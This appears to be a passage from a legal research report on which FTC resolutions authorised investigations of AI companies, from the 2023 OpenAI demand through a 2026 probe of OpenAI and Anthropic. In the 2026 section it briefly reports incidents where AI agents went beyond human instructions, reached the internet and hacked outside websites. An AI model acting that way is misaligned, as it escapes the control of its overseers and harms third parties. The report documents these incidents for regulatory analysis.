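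The FTC withdrew this CID on 16 April too. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Friedrich then denied an injunction for lack of irreparable harm, though NewsGuard can ask again. NewsGuard appealed. It argues that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026), a summary dated 30 June. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that a D.C. Circuit panel has questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm. No decision was known by 5 December 2026.

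The Media Matters rulings are useful to AI companies because they show that a court can block a CID before the FTC tries to enforce it, if there is enough evidence of retaliation. But they are preliminary and do not make a broad demand unlawful in itself. The NewsGuard ruling shows that a company can lose even when the judge thinks the demand is too broad, especially if the company has already complied with much of the demand or the FTC has withdrawn it.

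Neither case would help the essay-checker company much. The First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising, and nobody at the FTC has attacked the company's opinions. An AI developer would have a more plausible claim if its chief executive had criticised the administration, or if a commissioner had publicly threatened it over its chatbot's political answers. The developer would still have to connect that speech to the CID.

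Defeating an investigation may not prevent a lawsuit. In June 2026 the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit, a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation violated the First Amendment, according to Techdirt's *FTC Sues Transgender Health Nonprofit* (2026).

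## Which AI investigations and cases can be traced to the resolution

As of 5 December 2026, no known public document showed that the FTC had used the AI resolution in any particular investigation. Staff have probably used it, perhaps often. But other FTC resolutions also cover most AI companies, and the documents that would show which resolution staff used usually stay with the agency and the recipient.

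### What counts as proof

The best evidence that an investigation relied on the resolution is the civil investigative demand (CID), because the FTC attaches a copy of the authorising resolution to it. A petition to quash or a court filing that reproduces the CID is just as good. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash* (2026), from an unrelated investigation of advertising boycotts, identifies the CID by its date and file number. A similar petition from an AI company would probably show which resolution the FTC had relied on.

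The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, which the agency sent to makers of AI companions in 2025, states which resolution authorized it. Its first sentence gives the resolution's date and full title, and the FTC enclosed a copy.

A statement by an FTC official naming the resolution would also be good evidence. A matching subject and date would be much weaker evidence, because the 2021 resolutions on algorithms and on deceptive conduct on the internet could also apply to many AI companies. Complaints and settlements rarely help, because they describe what the company allegedly did rather than how staff obtained the evidence.

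Lawsuits to enforce CIDs could also provide proof, since the FTC would have to show a judge its authority for issuing them. However, the agency's December 2025 report on its court cases listed none to enforce subpoenas or CIDs at any level of the federal courts (FTC, 2025). The agency could still have issued many demands without needing or wanting to sue.

### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The best documented FTC demand to an AI company predates the resolution. On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post published a partly redacted civil investigative demand (CID) that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. According to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), the demand contained 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices, and whether it had put consumers at risk of harm, including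 reputational harm.

The FTC asked OpenAI where it got its training data, how it assessed the safety of products before launch and what it did about its models' false statements about real people. It also asked about a March 2023 incident that exposed some users' personal data. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* describes further questions about advertising, about complaints over safety problems and about "prompt injection", in which an attacker gets a model to ignore its earlier instructions.

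The CID cited Section 5 as the law OpenAI might have violated. Alston & Bird noted that the CID also covered whether seeking monetary relief would be in the public interest. The AI resolution later covered the same question.

It is less clear which resolution authorised the CID. Alston & Bird noted that the Post appeared to have published only part of the CID. In a September 2023 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked Chair Lina Khan who had signed the CID, whether the Commission had voted on it and whether an omnibus resolution covered it. Cruz cited the published pages by number, so they presumably did not answer his questions. No public reply from Khan is known.

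The FTC must have had a resolution, because the statute requires one. It could have used either of the two 2021 resolutions mentioned above or adopted a new one for this investigation. In any case, the FTC could already compel a leading AI developer to answer detailed questions about training and safety.

Cruz also argued that the FTC was trying to regulate AI and constitutionally protected speech without authority from Congress. He was particularly worried by questions about "disinformation" and about users who had found ways around ChatGPT's filters. A company could make the same arguments against a CID under the AI resolution, which gives the FTC no new authority over speech.

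An FTC spokesperson declined to comment on the OpenAI investigation in July 2023, according to Fortune (2023). As of 5 December 2026, there was no known lawsuit, settlement or closing letter from the investigation. If it was still open after the November 2023 vote, staff could have sent OpenAI more civil investigative demands (CIDs) under the AI resolution, but nothing public shows that they did.

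### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024, ten months after the vote, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases about deceptive AI claims and AI tools that could help people deceive others. The investigations in at least two of these cases probably began before the resolution existed, so a case's date and subject alone are not enough to trace it to the resolution.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers to check its output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service. The order, which the FTC finalised in early 2025, also bars it from claiming without evidence that its service can replace a professional.

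Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. According to the FTC's complaint, a user could type in very little and get a review full of details the user had not supplied, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The agency argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers, but did not allege that Rytr had posted fake reviews itself. ArentFox Schiff had predicted in 2023 that the FTC might extend this theory to AI. Rytr paid nothing but agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. The Commission approved the case 3-2, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

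The other three cases were lawsuits against companies that allegedly promised that AI would help customers earn large sums from online shops. The FTC said Ascend Ecom had defrauded customers of at least $25 million and FBA Machine had cost its customers more than $15.9 million. It accused Ecommerce Empire Builders of charging almost $2,000 for training programmes, or tens of thousands of dollars for a ready-made shop. The AI resolution clearly covers services like these, but the FTC had been suing sellers of dubious money-making schemes for decades and didn't need an AI resolution to investigate them.

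File numbers give a clue to when some of these investigations began:

| Matter | FTC file number |
|---|---|
| DoNotPay | 232-3042 |
| OpenAI CID (2023) | 232-3044 |
| Rytr | 232-3052 |
| AI resolution | 232-3087 |

The first two digits appear to stand for the fiscal year, and fiscal year 2023 ended on 30 September 2023. If the FTC assigned the remaining digits in order, it opened the DoNotPay file before the OpenAI file, so no later than July 2023, and the Rytr file before the file for the resolution. The numbering doesn't show when staff issued particular CIDs. They could have opened the DoNotPay and Rytr investigations with voluntary requests or under an older resolution, then used the AI resolution in 2024.

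### Workado

The Workado case would be the best candidate if subject matter were enough to trace a case to the resolution. Workado sold a tool called AI Content Detector, which it advertised as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose content. Workado had said that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the complaint, the underlying model had been built to classify only academic writing.

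The FTC announced a settlement with Workado on 28 April 2025 and finalised it on 28 August. Workado paid nothing, but had to stop making accuracy claims it could not support, keep the evidence for any future claims, notify customers and file compliance reports for several years.

The AI resolution covers products that purport to detect AI, as Workado's did. The match is closer than in any of the other cases, but it doesn't prove that the FTC used the AI resolution, because the 2021 resolution covers deceptive conduct on the internet, including an exaggerated accuracy claim on a website. The FTC has not said when it opened the investigation, whether it sent Workado a CID or which resolution it used. A small company might well have answered questions voluntarily, without a CID.

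### Two studies with their own resolutions

The FTC also ordered AI companies to provide information for two industry studies under Section 6(b). Neither study relied on the 2023 resolution.

The first inquiry came on 25 January 2024, nine weeks after the vote, when the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *FTC opens inquiry into Big Tech AI investments*, 2024). The FTC was examining more than $19 billion that the three larger companies had invested in the two AI developers (Fortune, 2024). The orders required the companies to file special reports for a study that had its own resolution. They were not part of a law-enforcement investigation, though Fortune called them "subpoenas". FTC staff published their findings in January 2025, warning that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and talent and make it harder for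 the AI developers to change partners.

The FTC used a different resolution for this study, even though the study began soon after the vote on the AI resolution and involved compulsory demands to leading AI companies about competition, one of the concerns the FTC had cited for that resolution. Attributing an investigation to the AI resolution based on its date and subject can therefore be wrong.

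In September 2025 the FTC began its study of AI companions, chatbots that imitate personal relationships. *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots* (Swift and Miller, 2025) lists seven recipients: Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies. The FTC asked the companies how they made money from users' engagement, tested for harm to children and handled the personal information users shared.

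In the separate resolution for this study, dated 10 September 2025, the FTC authorised "any and all compulsory process available to it" in connection with the inquiry. It cited Section 6 of the FTC Act and also Section 20, which governs CIDs, so staff could argue that the resolution supports a CID about a companion chatbot as well as special reports. A later demand about chatbots and children might therefore rest on this resolution rather than the November 2023 one.

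### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr reversal

The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC investigations and orders, in which the FTC was to seek, where appropriate, to change or cancel any order that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, including its ban on review-writing services. It concluded that the 2024 complaint had not adequately alleged a violation of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson, who was now chair, had dissented from the original case.

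Neither the Action Plan nor the Rytr reversal changed the AI resolution. The reversal concerned the complaint and the order, not how staff had gathered evidence. It fits the FTC's shift away from cases about tools that others might misuse. The FTC still pursues false claims about AI products, and it finalised the Workado order five weeks after the Action Plan appeared.

The review also did not stop the FTC from starting new AI investigations. The largest known one began about a year after the plan.

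### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The New York Post first reported the investigation. A senior FTC official called the investigation "industry-wide", according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond human instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites.

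CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC launched the investigation in the summer, so it was not simply a reaction to the latest of those incidents. The agency also confirmed this investigation publicly, whereas in 2023 it would not comment on the OpenAI investigation even after the CID leaked.

The FTC sent CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was gathering information about possible consumer protection violations. Most of what is known about the contents comes from an anonymous source who spoke to Axios reporter Curi. The source said that each CID was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify and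 to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

The first of those plans went ahead within two weeks. Curi (2026) reported in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had sent testimony demands for Anthropic executives on 26 October. This time the source was an FTC spokesperson, who said people at other AI companies had also received demands but did not identify them.

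The outside organisations probably include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as under investigation. CBS reported only that the FTC planned to request information from it, according to a summary in *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The difference matters to METR because an evaluator might hold useful test results without being suspected of anything, but the FTC could send it a CID in either case. As of 5 December, there was no known public confirmation that METR had received one.

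Anthropic disclosed its CID in the public filing for its planned share offering. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing described a demand for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. According to Curi, Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A company's account of its own CID is better evidence than an anonymous description, though the two accounts broadly agree in this case. None of the news reports, including those by Almazora and Curi, identifies the resolution that authorised the demand.

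The AI resolution is the most likely authority. It covers both companies' main products and the unfair or deceptive practices the FTC says it is investigating, and staff could use it without asking for another vote. It applies less clearly to the incidents that involved unreleased models, because it covers "products and services". The FTC could answer that a test of a future product is still part of an investigation of that product, or that the incidents are relevant to what the companies have told customers about safety. The request for marketing materials suggests that staff have at least considered the second argument.

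Staff could instead have used the 2021 resolutions, or the Commission could have adopted a new one, as it did for AI companions. The gap between the summer and mid-October would have left time for a vote, but also for drafting two very long demands under the existing resolution, so the timing is little help in deciding between these possibilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic presumably know which resolution authorized their civil investigative demands (CIDs), because the FTC should have attached it. Either company could make it public by filing a petition to quash. If the FTC served them on 14 October, the ordinary deadline for a petition was 3 November, although FTC officials can extend it. No petition from either company was known by 5 December.
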